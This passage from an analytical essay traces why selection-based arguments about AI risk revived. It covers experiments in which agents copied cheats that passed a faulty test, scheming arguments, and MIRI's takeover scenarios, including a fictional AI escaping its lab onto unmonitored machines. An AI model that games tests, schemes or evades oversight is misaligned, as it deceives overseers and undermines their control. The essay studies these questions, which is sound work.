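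The token market did not directly reward or penalize accuracy, yet accuracy collapsed. Language models get more sums right when they write out their working, but doing so cost money in this market. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82. Prompts from the final rounds included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral version.

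Poor answers spread because the agents that gave them were cheap to run. None of the agents was scheming. They had no memory and received no feedback, and nobody told them how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt.

The neutral version provides the comparison that Vallinder and Hughes lacked. Accuracy rose there too, from 38% to 67%, which suggests that the rewriting model tends to add careful instructions, though with ten runs the rise could be due to chance. The best estimate of selection's effect in the accuracy market is therefore the 27 points between 67% and 94%, not the whole rise from 37%. That estimate may be too low, because the neutral version replaced two agents a round and the accuracy market only 0.74 on average, so rewriting had more chances to improve the neutral prompts. In the token market, selection worked against this upward drift and left accuracy 57 points below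 the neutral level.

Few customers would knowingly keep paying for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor performers are less likely to succeed where someone checks their work, but point out that in some domains people can't check or don't bother. They used one model and one kind of task, and adjusted some settings after a pilot. They also wrote the market rules themselves, which matters for the dispute over whether today's AI is domesticated.

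They suggest a follow-up in which the market prices both traits. Their averages allow a rough guess at the result if agents pay for each token and pay a fine for each error. The careful agents from the accuracy market write 283 more tokens per answer than the silent ones from the token market, and make 84 fewer errors per 100 answers. The two kinds would do equally well if the fine equaled the price of about 337 tokens (283 ÷ 0.84). With a smaller fine, the silent agents would have the advantage. If customers noticed only half of the errors, the fine would have to be twice as large for the two kinds to do equally well.

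### When cheating spreads by imitation

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) examines whether agents cheat more after seeing others cheat. It covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so a correct program would always fail it. An agent could act honestly by submitting the correct program or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

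Unlike the agents at Hugging Face, these agents did not have to look for bad examples. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so an agent's earlier inclinations can't explain why it saw one. A single planted cheat with an "accepted" label raised cheating from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% in another. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly all cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw the rejected cheat went on to cheat.

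The one clear exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents that could each see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where honest agents posted warnings, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

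This is transmission, not yet selection. Each agent continues as exactly one agent in the next round whether or not it cheats, so every agent has a relative fitness of 1 and the covariance between fitness and cheating is zero. The whole 19-point rise therefore belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, which here reflects agents changing their behaviour from one round to the next.

The answer is different if we count solutions instead of agents. A cheat that three neighbours copy leaves more descendants than an honest program that one neighbour copies. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vallinder and Hughes treat ideas and behaviours as evolving, and on that view this is selection among ideas. It would be selection among AI systems only if operators also kept or copied the agents that cheated, or trained new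 ones on their work, because their results looked better.

The faulty test accepted cheats and rejected correct programs, so a company that saved only accepted work for later agents to learn from would be saving the cheats. But cheating did not spread far in these experiments. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, against 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that entered a shared memory or a training set would have lasting effects.

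### A company that slowed down

Companies still have some choice under competition. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about two-thirds of the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed at its release, but a delay in pretraining may delay the finished product by less.

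The delay gives the rest of the world much less time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has dangerous capabilities arriving a median of two to three days later. Lifland thinks this slightly understates the effect, which is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group expects a larger effect from another Anthropic commitment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If the company did this throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

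Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom but describes an opposing force, a "Race to the Top". According to Amodei, many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In selection terms, skilled workers favour companies with a trait that is good for people, and rivals then imitate it. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, without figures, but the mechanism is plausible while such workers are scarce. It would weaken if AI took over their work.

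Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. One wondered whether it had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. The commenter who mentioned distillation listed other sacrifices, including moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, but also thought that Anthropic was under less pressure because Chinese companies were falling behind and safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount. On that reading, Anthropic slowed down when it had less to lose by doing so. It is not yet known whether Anthropic will lose customers to faster rivals, since pretraining of the delayed model will not begin before January 2027.

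## Did a larger field with new disciplines produce the revival?

The most relevant experiments came too late to start the revival, so perhaps new people started it. Economists, evolutionary biologists and political scientists are used to asking what survives competition among many firms, organisms or states, while much of the older work on AI risk was about what a single AI system would want. If AI safety recruited many such people after 2022, along with philosophers who study evolution or institutions, they might have brought population-level thinking with them. In that case, we should find that they arrived before the argument became prominent and wrote the texts that revived it.

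### How much the field grew

The field grew from about 400 full-time staff to about 1,100 in three years, according to one set of estimates that adds up staff organisation by organisation.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research staff | 300 | 600 | 2 times |
| Non-technical staff, in areas such as policy and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 5 times |
| Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" | 45 | over 300 | more than 6 times |

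Non-technical staff made up a quarter of the total in 2022 and about 45% in 2025.

These figures are rough. The 2025 estimates cover more organisations than the 2022 ones, so some of the apparent growth comes from finding groups that already existed. The newer estimates also use each organisation's present staff count for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind counts as having had 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. This overstates the field's past size. The newer estimate for 2016 is more than 100 technical researchers, while the older one was fewer than 50. Someone who was around in 2015 remembered 30 at most.

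Under this method, the total can rise only when a new organisation opens, so the estimated 21% annual growth in technical staff leaves out all hiring by existing groups. That rate compounds to 77% over three years, compared with the doubling in the table.

The staff numbers are guesses from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The list includes Apart Research twice. It also counts 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), while someone who works there counted about 18. It omits many Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety outside dedicated organisations. Correcting these problems could change the totals a good deal, but it is unlikely to turn growth into decline.

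Any headcount also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and economic harm. They find that people in the field often use a narrower definition, centred on catastrophes from future systems. An economist who studied automation's effects on workers in 2018 was already in AI safety by the broad definition, but would join the field by the narrow one only after turning to catastrophic risk.

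The bigger problem here is that the estimates don't record anyone's discipline. "Non-technical" covers campaigners, civil servants and lawyers as well as economists. The technical list does sort organisations by topic, but it labels only two interdisciplinary, with five staff each. Two more work on "multi-agent alignment", with 11 staff between them. Together, these four organisations account for 21 of 645 technical staff, or about 3%. Biologists and economists may also work in the other organisations, but most of those study language models, test them for dangerous abilities or try to work out what happens inside them.

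*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) suggests that newcomers mostly went into this practical work. It lists 323 events in the field's history up to June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation or the award of a grant. "Foundations and strategy", the category that includes broad reasoning about humanity's future, fell from about six of nine events (67%) in 2005–2013 to about five of 82 (6%) in 2024–2026, so work of this kind stayed roughly steady while other work grew. Its search covered recent years more thoroughly than early ones, which exaggerates the growth. Still, a field moving towards experiments on language models is unlikely to have attracted a surge of newcomers with theories about competition.

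### A community with its own forums and funders

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, have studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and trace its ideas to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They examined four of its activities:

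- web forums and career advice, which bring people in;
- forecasts of AI progress;
- research papers on safety;
- prize competitions.

They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. In one path they consider realistic, a computer science student joins a group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and chooses a career meant to reduce AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models and follows safety research on the same forums. Someone who enters this way learns what existing members think before contributing. If most newcomers entered this way, growth would spread the community's existing views more than it would change them.

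Other observers have described the community as too closed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that trains, funds and publishes its own researchers largely outside universities. To join the Alignment Forum, one of its main venues, researchers need the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment for a living. Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, wrote in 2023 that researchers outside academia gave him three reasons for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Transformer warns that a few ideas can come to dominate a community like this. The outlet is itself part of that community, as it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety.

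Insiders were discussing selection arguments on their own forums before newcomers pressed them. Critch's 2021 stories about companies escaping human control have 271 points and 64 comments on LessWrong, and a November 2020 post on which research areas matter for humanity's survival has 204 points. Some of the votes may have come later, and readers also upvote posts they disagree with, but the argument was visible. It lacked standing, and a closed community can deny that to its own members as easily as to outsiders.

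### The authors were already there

Most of the revival's early writers, including Hendrycks, had worked on AI safety before 2022. In 2021, as a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, he was already writing on a forum about who would compete to build safe AI, according to a 2023 profile in TIME. He founded the Center for AI Safety after finishing his doctorate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a paper he co-wrote in 2019 as an example of safety research on robustness, the ability of AI systems to handle altered inputs.

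In the profile, Hendrycks called competitive pressures the largest risk factor, but he thought the rivalry between companies might be something of a distraction from the coming one between militaries. He gave an 80% chance that an international AI arms race would end in a catastrophe that could kill most or all of humanity. His concern about competition therefore extended to states as well as AI agents. He had come to it as a computer scientist who borrowed from biology.

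Critch trained as a mathematician and had been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A later post by Critch mentions a 2018 draft of the report on existential safety that he and Krueger published in May 2020. According to CHAI's *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), the report covers 29 research directions and introduces "prepotence". Prepotence is weaker than superintelligence and AI would probably reach it sooner, but it would already threaten humanity's existence. Later that year Critch discussed the report on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute (2020), including which alignment problems commercial incentives would solve and how spreading responsibility among many people could leave the rest unsolved. Both ideas appear again in the production web story, which Critch later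 published with Russell, who had founded CHAI in 2016.

Krueger therefore also counts as a long-time member who had made a related argument early. Kulveit had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed. Nora Ammann, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, helped found PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers who study biological and social systems into AI safety. We can't tell from these careers when Kulveit and Ammann came to believe that people could lose their influence gradually. But Ammann's role in PIBBSS does show that insiders sought out people from other disciplines, so some of the field's new variety came from its members' existing interest in complex systems.

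### A newcomer who already believed it

David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, looks more like a newcomer. His CV lists years of work on generative models and other parts of machine learning, but no obvious safety papers before 2023. From June 2023 to October 2024 he led a team at Anthropic that designed tests of whether the company's models could undermine safety evaluations. A survey of the field would probably have counted him as joining after ChatGPT.

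But David Duvenaud had already discussed the future of AI in an interview on 2 February 2022, almost ten months before ChatGPT's release (Gates 2022, *Interview with David Duvenaud*). He called himself a "hanger-on" to the AI safety world and estimated that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on safety research, including papers he had abandoned. He expected most people to become economically marginal even before AI surpassed human abilities, because "there's such a huge economic incentive to take humans out of the loop". He thought people who stopped being useful would inevitably lose power. By the time they noticed, he thought, it would be too late, because anyone who resisted would lose out economically and those who had done well from the system would defend it.

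These are recognisably the ideas of the paper he helped write three years later. He also told Gates that he had read a lot of Christiano and Critch, and he was surprised to think his own views might be unusual among safety researchers. He had probably learned part of the argument from the community he later joined. As in the earlier example of 750 newcomers, his hiring would have changed the field's average view without anyone changing their mind that year.

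He may have changed his mind more about how bad this future would be than about how it would come about. In 2022 he described a world of marginal but comfortable people, with excellent video games and better drugs, and called it fairly optimistic because so many present jobs are miserable. By August 2025, according to Wiblin's summary of a later interview, he saw a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values would be destroyed by 2100. We can't measure a change from these answers because the questions were different, and the 2022 one was about life in about 50 years. He was also deeply pessimistic in the 2022 interview about governments using AI to control people. Events after 2022 may have made him more worried about an argument he already accepted.

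In the later interview, with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, he credited Kulveit with developing the paper's argument about culture, where population-level thinking is especially clear. Ideas and customs spread from person to person and can help or harm the people who adopt them. Groups with harmful customs used to die out or fall to groups with better ones. His extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that he says believed in neither violence nor sex. Prosperity and a shared global culture have weakened this check, a worry he takes from the economist Robin Hanson. AI systems may soon also create culture and pass it on to one another, with less and less need for it to suit humans.

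In this argument, part of the danger comes from too little selection among human groups, whereas in the purchasing example it came from strong selection among AI agents. The argument draws on economics and the study of cultural evolution, as the newcomer hypothesis predicts. But Kulveit was its source in the paper, and Duvenaud had already mentioned Hanson's ideas about a competitive expansion into space when he spoke to Gates. The field therefore didn't need newcomers from economics after 2022 to supply these ideas.

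### What later arrivals added

Müller and Szathmáry fit the hypothesis much better. They applied an established theory from evolutionary biology to AI risk, and their PNAS paper with Steels brought selection arguments to readers who might never have read an AI safety forum. But the revival was already three years old when that paper appeared.

Philosophers contributed a clearer account of how a catastrophe could build up slowly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes:

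- A **decisive** risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that drives humanity to extinction or permanently damages its potential. The standard example is a superintelligent AI that takes over.
- An **accumulative** risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes a collapse that can't be reversed.

On the decisive route, a single superintelligence can reach almost every important system and becomes harder to stop with each gain in power. On the accumulative route, many AI systems cause local damage that spreads through particular parts of the economy, politics or the military and makes other damage worse.

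Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Fake media have made it hard to know what is true, household devices are easy to hack, states watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information turn on one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars that governments are too weak to contain.

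This is not a selection argument, because none of the disruptions has to spread by beating a safer alternative. The story would work equally well if every harmful system were an isolated mistake. It also differs from gradual disempowerment, which could happen while electricity and food supplies continued as normal. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that disruption can spread quickly, but economies recovered, so it gives little support to the claim that a collapse would be permanent.

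The distinction helped make slow catastrophes a respectable subject in philosophy. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* draws heavily on it to criticise a model of AI risk that, in her view, leaves out some ways an existential threat could arise. Selection arguments may have benefited, because readers who accept that disaster can be gradual have one less reason to dismiss them. However, Kasirzadeh was not quite a newcomer. Kasirzadeh's academic page lists a 2021 visiting position at DeepMind working on AI ethics, and Tech Policy Press' *Atoosa Kasirzadeh* mentions a fellowship in AI governance at Oxford. Kasirzadeh's paper names Hendrycks among researchers who had moved beyond the decisive picture by 2022.

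Outsiders also supplied some of the strongest criticism. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who know evolutionary theory well, describe today's AI systems as domesticated. The economist Tyler Cowen wanted a formal model from Hendrycks. Knowing evolution or economics was not enough to convince these three of selection arguments, and it helped them find the weak points. A field with more such people would probably discuss these arguments better, but it would not necessarily believe them more.

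### An audience for an old argument

The field's growth did not start the revival. The revival's two 2023 texts came from Hendrycks, Critch and Russell, who had all worked on AI safety for years. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, but both texts had already been out for months by then. The field also grew before 2022, but anyone who credits that growth with the revival would have to explain why the argument stayed on the margins for so long.

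The field's growth did change who was there to read the argument. If the headcounts are roughly right, the field added about 700 full-time staff between 2022 and 2025, and about 400 of them worked outside technical research, including many in government bodies. A paper about how states and markets could stop serving people is more useful to someone who works on institutions than to someone who looks for deceptive patterns inside a language model. Such readers could have raised the argument's standing by teaching it, citing it and inviting its authors to speak, even if few of them became more confident that it was true.

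A larger audience can also affect what insiders write. Hendrycks wrote for general readers. He, Critch and Russell may have had their ideas for years and decided only in 2023 that enough people would listen. Duvenaud had mixed feelings about this kind of success. In February 2022 he told Gates that AI safety would probably become high-status eventually, and called this "the beginning of the end" because people who care mainly about status tend to let a field drift.

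## Did selection arguments gain because MIRI's pessimism lost standing?

For years the best-known case for fearing AI came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and especially from its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. If researchers lost faith in that case after 2022, some of them may have turned to selection arguments as another way to explain why AI is dangerous.

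### Why MIRI's view left selection little to do

MIRI holds that superhuman AI built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI progress will not stop at human level, that superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals, and that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. They expect the step from human-level to far superhuman ability to be short, as it was in Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. In the scenarios Yudkowsky is known for, a single failure with one very powerful system is enough to end humanity.

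Selection needs several competitors and repeated rounds of copying. In the purchasing example, the share of agents that order without approval took three years to rise from 25% to 90%. If an AI could seize control within weeks of overtaking people, the market would not complete one round of copying before then, and the AI would have no rivals afterwards.

Near-certainty about takeover also leaves little probability for anything else. Suppose a researcher gives takeover a 95% chance and thinks that, without a takeover, selection has a 50% chance of ending badly. The probability of a bad outcome from selection is then 2.5%. If the researcher later cuts takeover to 40%, that probability rises to 30%, twelve times as high, without any new evidence about selection. This reasoning is sound, because selection is slow and can do its damage only if a takeover hasn't happened first.

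But this could have mattered only to people who had been nearly as pessimistic as MIRI. In the 2020 survey, the median respondent put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 10% and attributed half of that to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control. Cutting that roughly 5% to zero would raise the probability of everything else by only about a twentieth. Most of the field already thought those scenarios unlikely enough for selection arguments to matter. If MIRI's decline helped selection arguments, it probably did so by changing what people discussed, taught and funded.

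### MIRI's change of course

Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation began working on how to make such AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in careful reasoning and existential risk.

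In 2013 MIRI made agent foundations its main focus, using mathematics to study idealised agents in the hope of understanding what a safe one would look like. Between 2017 and 2020 it concentrated on a new agenda that involved more engineering, and it kept much of its work private for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that this push had "largely failed". Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" on 1 April 2022. The announcement was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but the despair about solving alignment was real.

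MIRI changed its strategy again in 2023, and in early 2024 it explained that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and it found the public and politicians more receptive than it had expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

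These dates only partly support the idea that selection arguments gained from MIRI's decline. MIRI lost confidence in its own research agenda more than two years before Hendrycks's paper, which left a gap in technical leadership. But the paper came out in the same month as the TIME article, when MIRI's pessimism was reaching a far wider public than before.

### What Christiano disputed

Within the field, the most thorough public criticism came from someone who shared many of MIRI's fears. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, answered a long list of reasons for doom that Yudkowsky had just published. Christiano listed 19 points of agreement, including a good chance that AI systems will deliberately disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt "coup". There were also 27 disagreements, many of them about speed and confidence:

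- Researchers can learn a lot from experiments and failures before any AI is able to take over.
- AI systems will get better at improving themselves gradually, and will speed up work on alignment as well as on capabilities.
- By the time one system could overpower humanity with exotic technology, other powerful systems will already have changed the world.
- Training rewards impressive results, so it would weed out an AI that hid its abilities while it waited for a chance to strike.

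A world like this has the many AI systems and the time for competition that selection arguments need. But another of Christiano's disagreements works against those arguments. Yudkowsky had compared AI training to natural selection. Christiano thought the analogy was weak because developers can shape training deliberately, and he preferred to compare training to animal breeding. He thought humans bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits, although the method might fail for minds far more capable than ours. Boudry made the same domestication objection to the paper on evolvable AI four years later. Anyone who gave up MIRI's view for this reason should have become more sceptical about selection arguments too.

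Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that "strong social and political pressures" would pull people away from thinking about takeover and towards talking about how AI shifts power, and that people would tend to replace the abrupt coup with "more boring stories". Gradual disempowerment is much less dramatic than a coup, so this was in effect a prediction that something like it would become popular whether or not the evidence favoured it. The prediction doesn't show that this is what happened, but Christiano made it before ChatGPT came out.

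### Evolution as an analogy and as a mechanism

In April 2023, two weeks after Hendrycks posted his paper, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope criticized a different argument from evolution, one used to support the idea of a "sharp left turn". This is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. Supporters of the idea point out that human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

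Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes that explosion to humans becoming able to pass on what they learned. In most animals, whatever an individual learns is lost when it dies. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. If culture preserved even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. AI developers already spend most of their computing power on the learning itself, so a similar leap isn't available to them. Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast, for instance if AI systems take over AI research, but expects the change to be less abrupt and easier to study in advance.

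The essay won one of two $50,000 first prizes, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The funder had asked for challenges to its views, so the prize shows that it took the criticism seriously, but not that it agreed. Critics of the essay replied that animals also pass on information by teaching, imitation and chemical signals, which makes it puzzling that no species before humans made such a large gain this way. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objected to Pope's rule that we should ignore evolution altogether once we know its mechanism doesn't carry over to AI. Applied consistently, this rule would exclude most arguments from historical precedent.

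In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticized an argument that an AI might scheme, which means behaving well in training while secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They were responding to a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, although MIRI's case has relied on similar reasoning. According to this argument, training should usually produce a schemer, because an AI with any of countless goals could behave well in training if it expected to gain by doing so, while only a few goals would make it behave well sincerely.

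Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning makes a false prediction about arithmetic. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits each. A network trained on 992 of these sums could answer the rest in a vast number of ways, almost all of them wrong. Yet networks trained this way learn to add. We learn little from counting possibilities unless we know which ones training favours. This is a good objection to treating every goal as equally likely, but it doesn't show that training favours harmless goals.

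Most of this criticism does not apply to selection arguments. MIRI used evolution as an analogy for training, while Hendrycks claims that selection actually operates on AI systems. If the Lewontin conditions hold, Pope's rule gives no reason to ignore evolution. This may help explain how evolutionary reasoning could gain standing while MIRI's well-known analogy was losing it. But Belrose and Pope also argue that deep learning would not be economically useful unless it strongly favoured networks that generalise as humans want. On that account, the market selects for systems that do what people ask, at least where people can tell whether they do.

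### Did evidence cost MIRI its standing?

The 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* show how some of the field saw MIRI in 2023 and early 2024. Nine respondents thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments like those in Yudkowsky's early essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Two criticised MIRI's use of idealised models of agents. Ajeya Cotra thought MIRI had been too secretive, and that secret results were likely to be poor because few outsiders had criticised them. Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster came up as an example of overly extreme messaging.

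Nobody from MIRI was there to answer, but Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended its approach. He argued that theory was the best anyone could do when MIRI did most of its theoretical work, because there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical. If he is right, MIRI's methods lost standing largely because the technology changed, and not for purely social reasons.

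Alex Turner offered more direct evidence against MIRI's conclusions. Older stories about AI often featured a system that, like a genie, took instructions too literally. Turner pointed out that if you ask a language model for a script that prints a cute message whenever you log in, it will usually write the script you had in mind, without a list of everything to avoid. Turner said that if models had needed such lists, that would have supported the older fears. In a memo posted under the name TurnTrout, Turner also wrote that the field was partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas".

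MIRI and its defenders have long argued that a superintelligence would understand very well what people want but might still want something else. Christiano accepted part of this in 2022, agreeing that an AI system would learn an accurate picture of the world more readily than a general habit of being nice. The script example is therefore strong evidence against disaster caused by misunderstanding, but much weaker evidence against disaster caused by an AI with its own aims.

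Critics also complain that Yudkowsky doubted for years that neural networks would lead to powerful AI, then kept the same conclusion when they did. People at MIRI reply that the conclusion never depended on the method. They add that neural networks make matters worse, because engineers train them without understanding the result. This reply is consistent, but if the conclusion would hold for almost any kind of AI, then observing how real systems behave can't weaken or strengthen it much. Christiano had asked for predictions on which MIRI's outlook would do better than its rivals. He thought that if nobody could name any, people should be very sceptical of claims that evidence supports that outlook.

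GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some people more pessimistic and others less so. Some MIRI staff found the models more impressive than they had expected and became more pessimistic, because AI able to destroy the world now seemed to need fewer further breakthroughs. Turner became less pessimistic because he saw that the models were reasonable about requests. Both reactions had a real basis, but the MIRI staff's concerned how soon dangerous AI might arrive and Turner's concerned how it might behave, and neither is strong evidence about whether harmful traits help AI systems spread.

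Social causes also played a part, including in MIRI's earlier success. Four interviewees thought too many people in the field deferred to a few leading figures, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom, without thinking enough for themselves. If deference had raised MIRI's standing above what its arguments justified, some of its later loss of standing was a correction.

### What happens when star scientists die

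Economists have studied whether prominent researchers hold back new ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared these scientists' narrow subfields, before and after each death, with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

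After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published much less in the subfield. Scientists who had never worked with the star published a little over 8% more, and within about five years this increase offset the collaborators' decline. The new papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many came from scientists outside the subfield. The stars had rarely controlled the grants or journals that newcomers would have needed, so outsiders seem to have stayed away mostly because they were reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own subfield.

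Something similar may have happened in AI safety. One reader of Christiano's post had privately written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky that overlapped a good deal with Christiano's. Another commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, replied "Why privately?!" and asked whether people had been afraid to disagree in public until Christiano did.

The comparison fails in other ways, though. Nobody died, and Yudkowsky and Soares became more visible after 2022. The economists could treat a death as the cause of what followed because its timing has little to do with whether a subfield's ideas are right. MIRI's troubles may well have come from problems with its ideas, and those problems would have encouraged alternatives anyway. The economists also had hundreds of subfields to compare, while AI safety is a single case.

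The revival's early authors also don't fit the pattern in the life sciences, where outsiders gained and collaborators lost. Most of them were insiders, and Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI, would probably count as a collaborator.

### A bestseller about takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. In the book, a fictional AI escapes from its laboratory, runs copies of itself on unmonitored machines and eventually releases a virus. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio among the 2025 book's admirers, and report that a congressman held it up in Congress. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, admitted that he had not seen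 as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares, and told readers to update their views too.

Other readers thought the case had not improved. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that the book relies on an analogy with evolution and offers no theory that data could refute. Soares has a partial answer, which Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Someone who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen can be sure of losing without knowing which piece will deliver checkmate. This explains why a forecast might be confident about the outcome but vague about the steps leading to it. But we trust the forecast about Carlsen because he has won many games, and superintelligence has no comparable record.

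By autumn 2026, AI takeover was getting more public attention than it had in years. Gioino reports that Soares took some hope from July's break-in at Hugging Face because the public had seen part of his case confirmed with no known lasting damage. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Soares thought it more than 50% likely that humanity had less than ten years left.

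People with more moderate views were worried too. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Wennerberg also found that few people outside a small community took such warnings seriously. The tech critic Paris Marx calls them a science-fiction storyline that helps AI companies advertise their products. The news site Zeteo published Soares (2026), *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, alongside a reply from Marx. MIRI's standing had therefore fallen among some technical researchers and risen with a large part of the public, while many tech critics had never thought much of it.

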